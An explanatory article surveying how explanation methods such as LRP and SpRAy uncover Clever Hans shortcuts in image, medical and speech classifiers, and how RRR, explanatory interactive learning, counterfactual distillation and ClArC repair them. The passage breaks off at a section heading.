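# Finding and removing Clever Hans behavior in machine-learning models

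## What Clever Hans behavior is and how explanations are used to find it

A machine-learning model shows Clever Hans behavior when it gets right answers by relying on a feature that correlates with the answer in its data but is irrelevant to the task. Its accuracy falls when that correlation no longer holds. The problem is most serious in fields such as medical diagnosis, where a model can pass its routine tests and then fail on patients from another hospital. Researchers look for the behavior mainly with explanation methods, which estimate how much each part of an input contributed to a model's decision. This work has led to two kinds of repair, one that trains the model on a person's corrections to its explanations and another that removes an unwanted feature from the model's internal representation.

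Clever Hans behavior is named after a horse in Berlin that, in the early 1900s, tapped out answers to arithmetic problems with its hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst, in *Clever Hans*, showed that the horse was responding to its questioners, who unknowingly jerked their heads slightly upward when the taps reached the right number. The horse then stopped tapping. Its answers were right 89% of the time when it could see the questioner, but only 6% of the time when large blinders blocked its view. Earlier trials with smaller blinders had misled several observers, probably because the horse could still see past the edges.

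A century later, researchers found similar behavior in an image classifier that was supposed to recognize horses. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two models on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarizes small image patches statistically and then applies a linear rule. The other was a deep neural network pretrained on the much larger ImageNet collection. The two had almost the same average precision on horses, a measure of how well a model ranks horse pictures above the rest. The Fisher vector classifier scored 80.45% and the neural network 81.60%.

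About a fifth of the horse pictures carried a copyright tag near the bottom edge, and the Fisher vector classifier had learned to rely on it. The classifier stopped detecting a horse when the researchers edited the tag out of a horse picture, and detected one when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow. Removing the tag barely changed the neural network's output. Nobody had noticed the tags, although the benchmark had been in use for almost a decade.

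The tag is a confounder, a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but is not what the label describes. It is also an artifact, a confounder that is a foreign element in the input, like a watermark or a border. Many confounders are not artifacts. The same classifier recognized boats by the water in the lower part of the picture, which is a natural part of a boat photograph, and it labeled a shipwreck on dry land "aeroplane". A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on either kind of confounder.

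### Why test accuracy hides a shortcut

Developers usually split one dataset into training and test data. If the tag appears with horses in the training data, it does in the test data too, so a model that relies on the tag scores well on both. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) notes that standard accuracy then overestimates how well the model will do elsewhere. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) points out that validation accuracy, which developers use to choose the best version of a model, is also a poor guide when the validation data share the confounder.

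The remedy in measurement is to sort the test images into groups, one for each combination of label and confounder, and to score every group separately. Take an invented test set of 1,000 pictures and a model that responds to the tag and nothing else:

| Label | Tag | Pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | present | 475 | 100% |
| Horse | absent | 25 | 0% |
| Other | present | 25 | 0% |
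| Other | absent | 475 | 100% |

Ordinary accuracy is 95%, because 950 of the 1,000 answers are right. Average group accuracy, the mean of the four figures in the last column, is 50%. Worst group accuracy, the lowest of the four, is zero. The minority groups are the two groups of 25 that lack the usual pairing of confounder and label, and ordinary accuracy gives them almost no weight.

These measures work only if someone has already identified the confounder and marked which test images contain it. Nobody had done this for PASCAL VOC, so the search had to start from the model's decisions.

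### Heatmaps, gradients and relevance

The explanation methods used here produce a heatmap, also called an attribution map, which scores how much each part of an input contributed to one decision. For an image, the heatmap usually has one score per pixel, drawn as colors over the picture.

The simplest score is the input gradient. If $f(x)$ is the model's output for an image $x$, the input gradient at pixel $p$ is $\partial f/\partial x_p$, the rate at which the output changes as that pixel changes. This measures sensitivity, which differs from contribution. In a linear model $f(x)=\sum_p w_p x_p$, the gradient at pixel $p$ is the weight $w_p$ for every image, but the pixel adds $w_p x_p$ to the output, which is zero if the pixel is zero.

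Lapuschkin and colleagues saw the difference between sensitivity and contribution in a network that played the video game Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall. The gradients peaked beside the ball, where a ball would have changed the network's prediction most, and did not highlight the tunnel that the network had learned to dig through the wall. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) highlighted the ball itself and, later in training, the tunnel. The comparison is not neutral because it comes from developers of LRP, but the distinction holds regardless.

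LRP starts with the output score and passes it backward through the network, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. Each neuron $j$ hands its relevance $R_j$ down to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed:

$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{k} z_{kj}}\,R_j$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of neuron $i$ to neuron $j$, typically the activation of $i$ times the weight of the connection. A neuron with relevance 6 whose two inputs contributed 2 and 1 passes down 4 and 2. Since the shares that each neuron hands down add up to one, nothing appears or vanishes on the way, and the total is the same in every layer:

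$$\sum_p R_p = f(x)$$

This conservation rule makes the pixel scores a breakdown of the output, so adding up the scores over the copyright tag gives the part of the "horse" score that LRP assigns to the tag. In practice, researchers use different variants of the propagation rule for different layers. Some variants favor positive contributions or keep the denominator away from zero.

Heatmaps can miss some of what a model relies on, whichever method produces them. According to Bender and colleagues, heatmaps can fail to show, among other things, a model's sensitivity to rescaling, shifts in position and an image's color profile. They also cannot highlight the absence of a feature. Delzer and Bender add that confounders that overlap the object, such as a background texture and a color cast, are hard to tell apart in a map of pixels. The copyright tag was easy to spot because it sat in a corner,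 well away from the horse.

### From single heatmaps to strategies: SpRAy

A heatmap can show that the model relies on the tag only if the picture has one, and about four in five horse pictures did not. A person would have to check many heatmaps for each class to be confident that a model has no shortcut. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore proposed SpRAy (Spectral Relevance Analysis), which clusters all the heatmaps for a class so that a person only has to inspect a few groups.

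1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every image of the class, and shrink the maps to a common size. The original study used 20 by 20 cells and got much the same results with 5, 10 or 50 cells a side.
2. Build a similarity graph. Each heatmap is a node, and an edge joins two heatmaps if either is among the other's $k$ nearest neighbors. The weight $w_{ij}$ is 1 for a joined pair and 0 otherwise, though graded similarities also work.
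3. Compute the spectral embedding. From the matrix $W$ of weights and the diagonal matrix $D$ that holds each node's total weight, form the graph Laplacian $L=D-W$ (in practice a normalized version of it) and find the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. Each heatmap's entries in these few eigenvectors become its new coordinates.
4. Cluster the heatmaps in the new coordinates with a standard algorithm such as k-means.
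5. Show the clusters to a person, who decides whether each one reflects a sound strategy or a shortcut.

The third step works because of an identity. For any assignment of numbers $v_i$ to the nodes,

$$v^\top L v=\tfrac12\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}(v_i-v_j)^2$$

which is small when linked nodes have similar numbers. If the graph falls into four unconnected pieces, there are four independent ways to give every piece a constant number, and exactly four eigenvalues are zero. Real clusters are usually joined by a few stray links, so their eigenvalues are merely close to zero, and a sudden jump to the next eigenvalue (the eigengap) indicates how many clusters there are.

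SpRAy separated four strategies in the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps for horse images: detecting a horse with its rider, the tag in portrait-format pictures, the tag in landscape-format pictures, and hurdles and other features of show jumping. The neural network's heatmaps formed a single main cluster. Clustering the photographs instead of the heatmaps did not isolate the tag, because the photographs grouped by composition and color. A tag of a few pixels has little effect on that grouping, but a large effect on a heatmap if the model relies on it.

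SpRAy also revealed that the neural network used image padding as evidence of an airplane, which the researchers had missed when they inspected heatmaps of all 20 classes by hand. The network accepted only square images, so the training procedure padded each picture by repeating its border pixels. For airplanes, the padding was mostly plain blue sky. Changing the padding method strongly affected the output. This finding is better evidence for SpRAy than the horse example, because the researchers already knew about the copyright tag when they ran the clustering.

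### Ranking a thousand classes

Inspecting eigenvalues by eye is feasible for 20 classes but impractical for the 1,000 in the usual version of ImageNet. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) added a score that ranks classes by how cleanly their heatmaps fall into clusters. They cluster the spectral embedding of a class several times, with different methods or numbers of clusters. To each clustering they apply Fisher discriminant analysis, which looks for directions in which the cluster means $\mu_k$ lie far from the overall mean $\mu$ while the points $x_i$ in each cluster stay close together. It compares the scatter between clusters, $\sum_k(\mu_k-\mu)(\mu_k-\mu)^\top$, with the scatter within them, $\sum_k\sum_{i\in k}(x_i-\mu_k)(x_i-\mu_k)^\top$. This gives each clustering a separability $R$, and the class's score $\tau$ is the mean of these values.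 A high $\tau$ suggests that the model uses distinct strategies within the class, one of which may be a shortcut.

Before testing the score, Anders and colleagues checked whether a simpler method would suffice. They made two versions of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, by adding a patch of 3 by 3 gray pixels to some of the pictures. In the Clever Hans version, they added the patch to 25% of the airplane pictures. In the backdoor version, which imitates a deliberate attack, they added it to 10% of all training pictures and labeled each of those "airplane" regardless of what it showed. They trained a network on each version and applied an existing outlier test designed to detect backdoors. The test takes the network's internal representations of all images with one label, finds the direction in which they vary most, and flags the images whose representations lie farthest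 out along it.

The test found the backdoor images perfectly, with an AUC of 1.0, but its AUC for the Clever Hans images was barely above 0.5. AUC is the chance that a randomly drawn marked image gets a higher outlier score than a randomly drawn unmarked one, so random guessing gives 0.5. The backdoor images were easier to find because a frog labeled "airplane" stands out in its class more than a real airplane with a gray patch does. The network could also classify its airplanes correctly without the patch and may have relied on it only weakly, which would have left less to find. A defense against planted backdoors therefore can't be relied on to find confounders that arise naturally.

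The first trial of SpRAy with the new score $\tau$ used handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. For each digit in turn, the researchers colored 20% of its training images, left all the others white and trained a network. They then colored every validation image, so that a network that had learned to associate the color with that digit would misclassify the others. For the digits 0, 3, 6, 7 and 9, the method worked as intended: accuracy fell below 30%, from 98 or 99% on clean images, and $\tau$ was high. For the digit 2, the network had hardly associated the color with the class, and $\tau$ was low. For the digit 1, $\tau$ was high although there was comparatively little confusion. SpRAy missed the shortcut for the digit 8, even though the researchers had planted it themselves. That network showed a relatively strong tendency to label colored digits "8", yet $\tau$ stayed close to zero.

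ImageNet had no planted feature to check against, so Anders and colleagues used their own reading of the images as the ground truth, which they call subjective. They ranked all 1,000 classes for VGG-16, a widely used image network, and went by hand through the 20 classes with the highest $\tau$, the 20 with the lowest and 63 random ones, noting which contained a likely Clever Hans feature. Among the top 20, the score agreed well with their judgment. Among the random classes and the bottom 20, its ordering was essentially random, because such features turned up only sporadically, though some did appear even in the bottom 20. A high score is therefore a good reason to look at a class, but a low score doesn't rule out a Clever Hans feature.

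The artifacts were easy to recognize. In the images, garbage trucks appeared with a watermark, cartons with two (one in Chinese characters across the middle), stoles with mannequin heads, and mountain bikes with a gray border. Many of the laptop images were renderings of the same machine from the same angle.

The "swimming trunks" class was harder. The researchers applied SpRAy to relevance scores inside the network as well as to pixel heatmaps, since deeper layers can represent more complex features. The clusters separated best at an intermediate layer. The researchers divided the images into 32 clusters and left out one at a time to see how far $\tau$ dropped. The two clusters that mattered most contained valid pictures of swimming trunks. The third contained men's bare upper bodies, which often appear with swimming trunks but should not count as evidence for them. Someone who checked only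 the most separable cluster would have concluded that the class had no Clever Hans behavior. Separability measures how distinct a strategy is, but people must still judge whether the strategy is legitimate for the task. Delzer and Bender have since found that SpRAy also performs poorly when the minority groups are very small.

### Shortcuts without labels, and in silence

All these models learned from labeled images. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), published in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2025 as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues studied models that learn without task labels and produce representations on which other models are built. They used PubMedCLIP, a model pretrained on medical images, as the basis for a COVID-19 detector for chest X-rays. The detector's class-balanced accuracy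 was 88.6%, but on scans from one of the two data sources it wrongly flagged 40% of the COVID-negative cases. The researchers then applied an extension of LRP that explains why a model treats two images as similar, and it highlighted text annotations on the scans. This analysis did not require knowing which source each scan came from. The flaw can also affect any detector built on the same representation.

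Kauffmann and colleagues found a different kind of confounder in a simple detector of manufacturing defects. Part of the detector's score came from fine, high-frequency image detail unrelated to defects. When they switched to a better image-resizing method, which smooths such detail away, the share of defects the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%.

Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, audited five collections of clinical speech recordings by cutting out the speech, which a classifier should need, and training on the remaining silence. On TORGO, a collection for the speech disorder dysarthria, silence gave an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall, where 1 is best) of 0.90, against 0.87 for the full recordings, using features from the speech model wav2vec 2.0. On a depression dataset, both gave 0.74. The two Parkinson's collections seemed less affected, with scores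 on the same features of 0.65 for silence against 0.75 for full audio in one and 0.46 against 0.74 in the other. The fifth collection has no healthy speakers, so Jouaiti and Ma predicted the recording site instead and reached 0.89 from silence alone.

The TORGO figures come from only 15 speakers, about three of them in the test set, and a pause can still contain a patient's breathing. But an explanation of a TORGO classifier supports the suspicion. Its most important features were related to loudness, which depends on the microphone and its distance from the speaker as well as on the voice. After Jouaiti and Ma evened out the loudness of the recordings, the score was 0.83 and the most important features described variation in the sound of the voice.

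## Training on corrections to the explanations

When a heatmap exposes a shortcut, developers can keep the same data and use corrections to the model's explanations as an extra training signal. Collecting new data without the confounder is often slow and expensive. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) introduced a simple form of this idea, known as RRR. A person marks the parts of an input that should not matter, and training penalizes the model for being sensitive to them.

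### The RRR penalty

Training adjusts a model's parameters $\theta$ to minimize a quantity called the loss. The RRR loss has three terms:

$$L=L_{\text{answers}}+\lambda_1 L_{\text{reasons}}+\lambda_2 L_{\text{size}}$$

where

$$L_{\text{answers}}=-\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk}$$

$$L_{\text{reasons}}=\sum_{n,d}A_{nd}\Big(\sum_{k}\frac{\partial \log\hat y_{nk}}{\partial x_{nd}}\Big)^2$$

$$L_{\text{size}}=\sum_i\theta_i^2$$

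The first term is the usual cross-entropy. For training example $n$, $y_{nk}$ is 1 if $k$ is the correct class and 0 otherwise, and $\hat y_{nk}$ is the probability that the model assigns to class $k$. The term is small when the correct classes get high probabilities. In the second term, $A_{nd}$ is 1 if a person has marked input feature $d$ (a pixel, for instance) as irrelevant in example $n$, and 0 otherwise, so the term adds up the squared input gradients at the marked features only. The third term is a standard penalty on large parameters. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ weight the two penalties.

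Take a logistic model with two features, the second of them marked irrelevant, and the input $(1,1)$ with a positive label. The model gives the positive class the probability $p=1/(1+e^{-(w_1x_1+w_2x_2)})$. Weights of $(1,3)$ and $(4,0)$ both give a score of 4 and $p=0.982$, so the first term cannot separate them. The gradient in the second term is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_2}\big[\log p+\log(1-p)\big]=w_2(1-2p)$$

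For the weights $(1,3)$ this is $3\times(-0.964)=-2.89$, and its square is about 8.4. For $(4,0)$ it is zero, so the penalty favors the model that ignores the second feature. The third term alone would favor the shortcut, because $1^2+3^2=10$ is less than $4^2=16$.

The same example shows why the penalty uses log probabilities, which Ross and colleagues found to work best. The gradient of $p$ itself is $w_2\,p(1-p)$, which is only 0.053 for the weights $(1,3)$ because $p$ hardly changes once the model is confident. The squared gradient is 0.003, too little to discourage the shortcut.

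Ross and colleagues penalized large gradients at irrelevant features rather than rewarding them at relevant ones, because the gradient at an irrelevant feature has a clear target of zero. Nobody knows in advance how large the gradient at a relevant feature should be, and it should often be small when the input is far from the decision boundary.

The researchers tested the penalty on datasets with planted confounders. Decoy MNIST adds a gray square to a corner of each handwritten digit. In the training images the shade depends on the digit (every 3 gets a shade of 180, for example), while in the test images it is random. A small network reached 96% test accuracy on the ordinary digits but only 55% on the decoy version. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, its accuracy returned to the ordinary level. Iris-Cancer joins four flower measurements to 30 measurements of breast tumors,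 so that both sets predict the label. Accuracy averaged 92% but fell to 81% when the researchers removed the flower measurements from the test data. A network trained with a penalty on those measurements did almost equally well with and without them.

These results used complete and correct annotations. To see how many were necessary, the researchers made small color images that a network could classify by either of two rules, one about the corner pixels and one about the top row. The network always learned the corner rule. Penalizing its use of the corners made it switch to the top-row rule, but this took about 1,000 annotated images, or 5% of the dataset. Fifty were enough when every training batch included annotated images.

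Validation accuracy is a poor guide for choosing $\lambda_1$ when the validation data share the confounder, because it tends to be higher with a weak penalty. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms of the loss are about equal. In their tests, this gave the highest accuracy on unconfounded data, and changing $\lambda_1$ by a factor of ten made little difference. With a much larger $\lambda_1$, the model failed to learn from the labels and did no better than chance.

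### Finding another explanation without annotations

RRR needs someone who knows which features to mark. For cases where nobody does, Ross and colleagues proposed "find-another-explanation", which generates the masks automatically. They train a first model without a mask and compute its input gradients on the training data. In each example, they mark the features whose gradient is at least a set fraction of the largest one, often 0.67. A second model, trained with a penalty on the marked features, has to learn a different rule. They then add the features with its largest gradients to the mask for a third model, and repeat the process until accuracy drops or the explanations stop changing. An expert examines the resulting models and picks the one whose explanations are soundest.

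On the color images, the second model used the top-row rule, and the third had noisy explanations and low accuracy, as expected with only two rules to find. On Decoy MNIST, one repetition recovered the ordinary accuracy, although some later models used the gray squares again. On Iris-Cancer, the later models had lower training accuracy but higher test accuracy. Someone who chose a model by training accuracy would have kept the one that used the shortcut, so the expert's judgment is essential.

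### Explanatory interactive learning

RRR takes the masks as given. Explanatory interactive learning (XIL) adds a procedure for collecting them, in which a person responds to the model's explanations as training proceeds. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, built it on active learning, where a program selects the unlabeled examples that would be most informative and asks a person to label them. Each round has four steps:

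1. The program selects an example.
2. It shows the person the example with the model's prediction and an explanation.
3. The person corrects the label if the prediction is wrong. If the prediction is right but the explanation is not, the person marks the parts that should not have counted.
4. The program adds the feedback to the training data and retrains the model.

An ordinary active learner collects only labels, so it gets no useful signal from an answer that is right for the wrong reason.

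The feedback can be a gradient penalty, as in RRR, or counterexamples, as in CAIPI, the method of Teso and Kersting. CAIPI copies the example, changes the part that the person marked and keeps the label. In the logistic model above, a counterexample to $(1,1)$ could be $(1,-2)$, still labeled positive. The weights $(1,3)$ give it a score of $-5$ and so the wrong answer, while $(4,0)$ still give 4. Counterexamples work with any kind of model, including those without gradients. CAIPI's explanations come from LIME, which also needs no gradients. LIME removes or changes parts of an input, records how the prediction changes and fits a simple model to the results.

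Teso and Kersting tested the counterexamples on a decoy version of Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. Test accuracy was 48% without corrections and 82% with one counterexample for every training image. With three or five per image, it was about 85%, similar to RRR. A simulated user who always marked the right pixels supplied the corrections. The model must also be able to represent the intended rule. On the color images from the RRR study, counterexamples had little effect on a standard linear classifier but a clear effect on one that favors rules with few features.

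### Correcting a classifier of diseased leaves

Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, tried XIL on a real scientific task, detecting disease in sugar beet. They sprayed plants with spores of *Cercospora beticola*, a fungus that causes Cercospora leaf spot, the crop's most destructive leaf disease. They then cut small discs from the leaves, laid them on agar (a nutrient gel) and photographed them on five consecutive days. They used a hyperspectral camera, which recorded many wavelengths at each pixel, from visible light into the near infrared (380 to 1,010 nanometers). They also made ordinary color images from three of these wavelengths. The dataset had 2,410 samples, 504 of them from healthy plants.

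A network trained on the hyperspectral images reached a balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies for the two classes) of 99%, and one trained on the color images reached 89%. The 99% figure was suspicious because only about half of the infected samples had visible spots. The researchers made heatmaps with Grad-CAM, which shows the regions that matter in a network's last convolutional layer, and clustered them as SpRAy does. The hyperspectral network relied on the leaf tissue for healthy leaves but on the agar for infected ones, even when the leaf had obvious spots. The agar under infected leaves reflected light differently, so it was a real but unwanted clue.

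A plant biologist judged that the background was never a valid reason for a prediction, so the researchers retrained both networks with everything but the leaf marked irrelevant. They applied the RRR penalty to gradients at the last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels. (A later method, RR-ClArC, also applies its penalty inside the network.) The hyperspectral network's accuracy fell to 95%, and its heatmaps now highlighted the leaf, often the disease spots. The color network's accuracy was 87%, but no value of $\lambda_1$ between 0.1 and 1,000 made it ignore the background completely. The researchers attribute this to the color images lacking light outside the visible range, which the corrected hyperspectral network mainly relied on.

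The test images contained the same agar clue, so the fall from 99% to 95% does not mean that the correction made the model worse. The researchers had no unconfounded test set, so they painted over the background of the test images. When they used the average background color, the uncorrected hyperspectral network scored 81% and the corrected one 87%. When they used the average color of the whole image, the uncorrected network scored 50%, which is chance, and the corrected one 82%. These scores are better evidence than the heatmaps, because the researchers had used heatmaps to choose $\lambda_1$. The corrected network still lost 8 to 13 points on the painted images, so it may still depend partly on the background, although painted backgrounds are also unlike anything in the training data.

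Schramowski and colleagues also applied RRR to the copyright tag in five classes of PASCAL VOC. The heatmaps stopped highlighting the tag, and test accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. Some loss was to be expected because the test pictures of horses also had the tag.

### Whether explanations affect trust

The plant study included an online experiment with 106 people on how explanations affect trust. Participants watched a simulated AI system classify 30 tiny black-and-white images, which were positive if both top corners were white. Its accuracy was 50% on the first ten images, 70% on the next ten and 100% on the last ten. One group saw only the predictions and the correct labels. The other two groups also saw red dots on the two pixels that supposedly mattered most. The dots eventually matched the correct rule in one of these groups and a wrong rule in the other.

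People who saw the wrong explanations trusted the system significantly less than the other two groups did, although its predictions were identical. Their belief that it had learned the correct rule did not rise significantly even after it stopped making mistakes. Correct explanations did not significantly increase overall trust compared with no explanations. People were willing to trust an accurate system without knowing how it made its predictions, which is how Clever Hans behavior goes unnoticed. Participants could not correct the explanations, so the experiment tested only the effect of seeing them, not the effect of the full XIL loop.

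Researchers still use XIL, for example in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (2026), but they know little about how reliable people's corrections are. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025) points out that most work has neglected order effects, in which earlier examples affect a person's judgment of later ones.

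### How the methods compare

*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) compared six XIL methods. Several of the researchers had also worked on the plant study, so the comparison is not independent. Four methods penalize wrong reasons and differ in the explanation they use: input gradients (RRR), Grad-CAM (RRR-G), influence functions (RBR) or contextual decomposition (CDEP). HINT rewards the model for relying on regions a person has marked as relevant, and the last method adds counterexamples. The table gives test accuracy in percent on the two decoy datasets and on ISIC19, a collection of skin lesion photographs in which colored patches beside the lesion are a confounder.

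| Training | Decoy MNIST | Decoy Fashion-MNIST | ISIC19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 78.9 | 58.3 | 88.4 |
| RRR | 98.8 | 89.4 | 88.1 |
| RRR-G | 97.4 | 78.6 | 88.4 |
| RBR | 99.1 | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| CDEP | 97.1 | 76.7 | 87.9 |
| HINT | 96.6 | 58.2 | 87.7 |
| Counterexamples | 98.9 | 87.7 | 87.5 |
| Data without decoys | 98.8 | 89.1 | – |

RRR and counterexamples recovered all or nearly all of the lost accuracy on the decoy data, but no method improved accuracy on the skin-lesion data. The researchers had removed images that contained patches from the ISIC19 test set, but other confounders remained. A model penalized for using one confounder can still use another. After the researchers used RRR to correct for the patches, heatmaps highlighted the dark corners of some photographs, a confounder they had not known about.

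Friedrich and colleagues also measured how much of the confounder's area each heatmap highlighted. On Decoy MNIST, RRR reduced this share from 23% to zero in heatmaps made from input gradients, the explanation it penalizes. In LIME's heatmaps, the share fell only from 60% to 32%. On ISIC19, the highlighted area also shrank, but accuracy did not improve, so a cleaner heatmap does not prove that the model's behavior has changed.

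In another test, the simulated user marked an arbitrary region containing neither the digit nor the decoy, which should have left accuracy unchanged. CDEP still gained 17.8 points on Decoy MNIST, nearly as much as with correct feedback (18.2), so its improvement on that dataset can't be attributed to the user's corrections. RBR lost 22 points. RRR changed by only 3 points, and it lost almost nothing when the user marked just half of each decoy. Counterexamples worked much less well with half-marked decoys, since the altered copies still contained the other half. They also required far more feedback than RRR, which needed only a few dozen annotated images. RRR, counterexamples and two of the other methods also worked when introduced after 50 rounds of ordinary training, which is useful because developers often discover a shortcut only after training a model.

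### Judging altered images instead of heatmaps

All these corrections refer to regions of an image or other separate features, so they are hard to apply to a confounder such as an object's size. In *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*, Bender, Anders and colleagues (2023) encountered this problem in images of rat ovaries used for toxicity testing. A network had to distinguish primordial follicles, which have one layer of granulosa cells around the egg cell, from growing follicles, which have more. LRP heatmaps indicated that the network was not using the cell layers, but did not show what it used instead.

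The researchers then used counterfactual explanations, which are versions of an input altered just enough to change the model's decision. Altering pixels directly tends to produce changes that people cannot see, so the researchers used a generative model to keep the altered images realistic. When the answer changed from "primordial" to "growing", the altered image showed a larger follicle, which suggested that the model was using size as a shortcut. The comparison with heatmaps is not exact, because the counterfactuals came from a second classifier trained on cut-out follicles. Size was still a useful clue, since a rule based on it alone would correctly classify 82% of the 1,507 images in the version of the dataset that Bender and colleagues described in 2025.

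Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) repairs models with such images. For each training image, it generates a counterfactual that changes the model's answer, and a teacher compares it with the original. Suppose enlarging a primordial follicle changes the model's answer to "growing". The teacher sees that the cell layers are unchanged, so CFKD adds the counterfactual to the training data with the label "primordial". If the cell layers had changed, the new answer would be legitimate. The model then trains on the extended data, and the process repeats. The added images work like CAIPI's counterexamples, but nobody has to mark a region or name the confounder beforehand.

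CFKD also provides a measure for choosing among the models from different rounds when the validation data contain the same confounder as the training data. This measure, "feedback accuracy", is the share of counterfactuals generated from validation images that the teacher accepts as legitimate. In the 2023 experiments, feedback accuracy rose and fell with accuracy on unconfounded test data, while ordinary validation accuracy did not.

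The 2025 study tested CFKD on five datasets. For the first four, the researchers used 1,000 images and set the strength of the confounding to 0.96, on a scale where 1 means the confounder always accompanies the label. The scores are average group accuracies in percent.

| Task | Confounder | Before | After CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Background brightness | 51.1 | 94.5 |
| Smiling faces | Copyright tag | 51.3 | 79.6 |
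| Blond hair | Sex | 72.7 | 79.1 |
| Cancer in tissue slides | Hospital | 55.3 | 78.7 |
| Follicle type | Follicle size | 65.9 | 83.9 |

CFKD also worked on the squares and the smiling faces when the confounder accompanied the label in every training image. Methods that give minority examples more weight cannot help in that case, because there are no minority examples to reweight.

In most of these experiments, the teacher was another network trained on data without the planted correlation. Developers with such data could train on it directly, so the scores show what CFKD can do with a very good teacher. On the squares, with weaker confounding, a human teacher also improved the model, though less than the network did. A teacher that answered at random reduced the model to chance level, which confirms that the gains come from the teacher's judgments and not just from extra images. The quality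 of the counterfactuals also matters. When the researchers tried three older generators in place of their own, none improved the cancer classifier, and two made it worse.

Generating the images was slow, and a person had to judge them one pair at a time. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) made generation up to 2,000 times faster in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*. Their method changes one learned feature at a time in the representation of a large pretrained model and turns the result back into an image. The teacher makes one decision per feature instead of one per image. The researchers tested the method on a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars. They found that the classifier relied on graffiti, a shortcut others had already reported, and on a view down a receding railway track, which was a new finding. One round of correction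 for the track raised average group accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%.

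## Removing a known artifact from the model's internal representation

Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) changes what the later layers of a network receive, whereas RRR changes the loss and CFKD changes the training data. Anders and colleagues proposed it to repair the shortcuts they had found in ImageNet. Each layer turns an image into a list of numbers, its activations, which define a point in a space of many dimensions. If a watermark shifts this point in roughly the same direction in every image, developers can estimate the direction and make the model insensitive to it. They only need to know which images contain the artifact, not which pixels it occupies. SpRAy's clusters can supply these labels.

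### Estimating the artifact's direction

The estimated direction is a concept activation vector (CAV). Kim and colleagues devised CAVs in 2018 to measure how sensitive a model is to a concept, such as stripes. Developers pick a layer, record its activations for examples with and without the artifact, and train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The CAV $v$ is the vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary and points toward the artifact examples.

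The examples used to estimate a concept activation vector (CAV) should all come from one class. If most horse pictures have a copyright tag and few other pictures do, comparing tagged and untagged pictures across the whole dataset would largely compare horses with everything else. The CAV would then point partly toward "horse", and removing it would make the model worse at recognizing horses. Delzer and Bender explain that comparing tagged horses with untagged horses avoids this, provided that both sets are typical of the class. The method therefore needs at least one class with both tagged and untagged examples. If every horse picture had the tag and no other picture did, developers could not estimate a CAV for the tag alone, but counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) could still work.

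### The projection

Both original versions of ClArC use the same formula:

$$h(x)=(I-vv^\top)x+vv^\top z$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector, $I$ is the identity matrix and $z$ is a fixed reference point. Multiplying a vector by $vv^\top$ keeps only its component along $v$. The formula therefore replaces the component of $x$ along $v$ with that of $z$ and leaves the perpendicular components unchanged. Every example then has the same value along $v$, so the later layers can't use that value to tell classes apart.

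Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) sets $z$ to the mean of the clean examples, which removes the artifact from every input. Augmentative ClArC (A-ClArC) sets $z$ to the mean of the artifact examples, which adds the artifact to every input. It then retrains the later layers.

Suppose the later layers compute the score $2x_1+x_2$, and a positive score means class A. The artifact raises $x_1$ and occurs in the training data only with class A. The legitimate evidence is in $x_2$. The clean examples have their mean at $z=(0,0)$. A class B input with the artifact lies at $(3,-2)$ and scores 4, so the model misclassifies it as class A. P-ClArC with $v=(1,0)$ moves the input to $(0,-2)$, where it scores $-2$ and the model correctly predicts class B.

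The repair fails if the direction is estimated badly. With $v=(0.6,0.8)$, the input's component along $v$ is only $0.6\times3-0.8\times2=0.2$, so the projection moves the input only to $(2.88,-2.16)$, where it scores 3.6 and remains in the wrong class.

P-ClArC needs no retraining in this example because the model already classifies clean inputs correctly, though Delzer and Bender note that it may need retraining when the artifact occurs in several classes. A-ClArC always needs retraining. If the artifact examples have their mean at $(3,0)$, A-ClArC moves a clean class B input from $(0,-2)$ to $(3,-2)$, which the unchanged model would classify as A. During retraining, the artifact no longer distinguishes the classes, so the later layers have to rely on $x_2$. Developers keep the earlier layers fixed because retraining them could change the artifact's direction, and $v$ would no longer match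 it.

In their experiments, Anders and colleagues used a milder form of A-ClArC that added the artifact to a random share of the examples from all classes. They pasted simple artifacts into the images and, for complex ones, mixed the CAV into the activations.

### Tests with the artifact in the images

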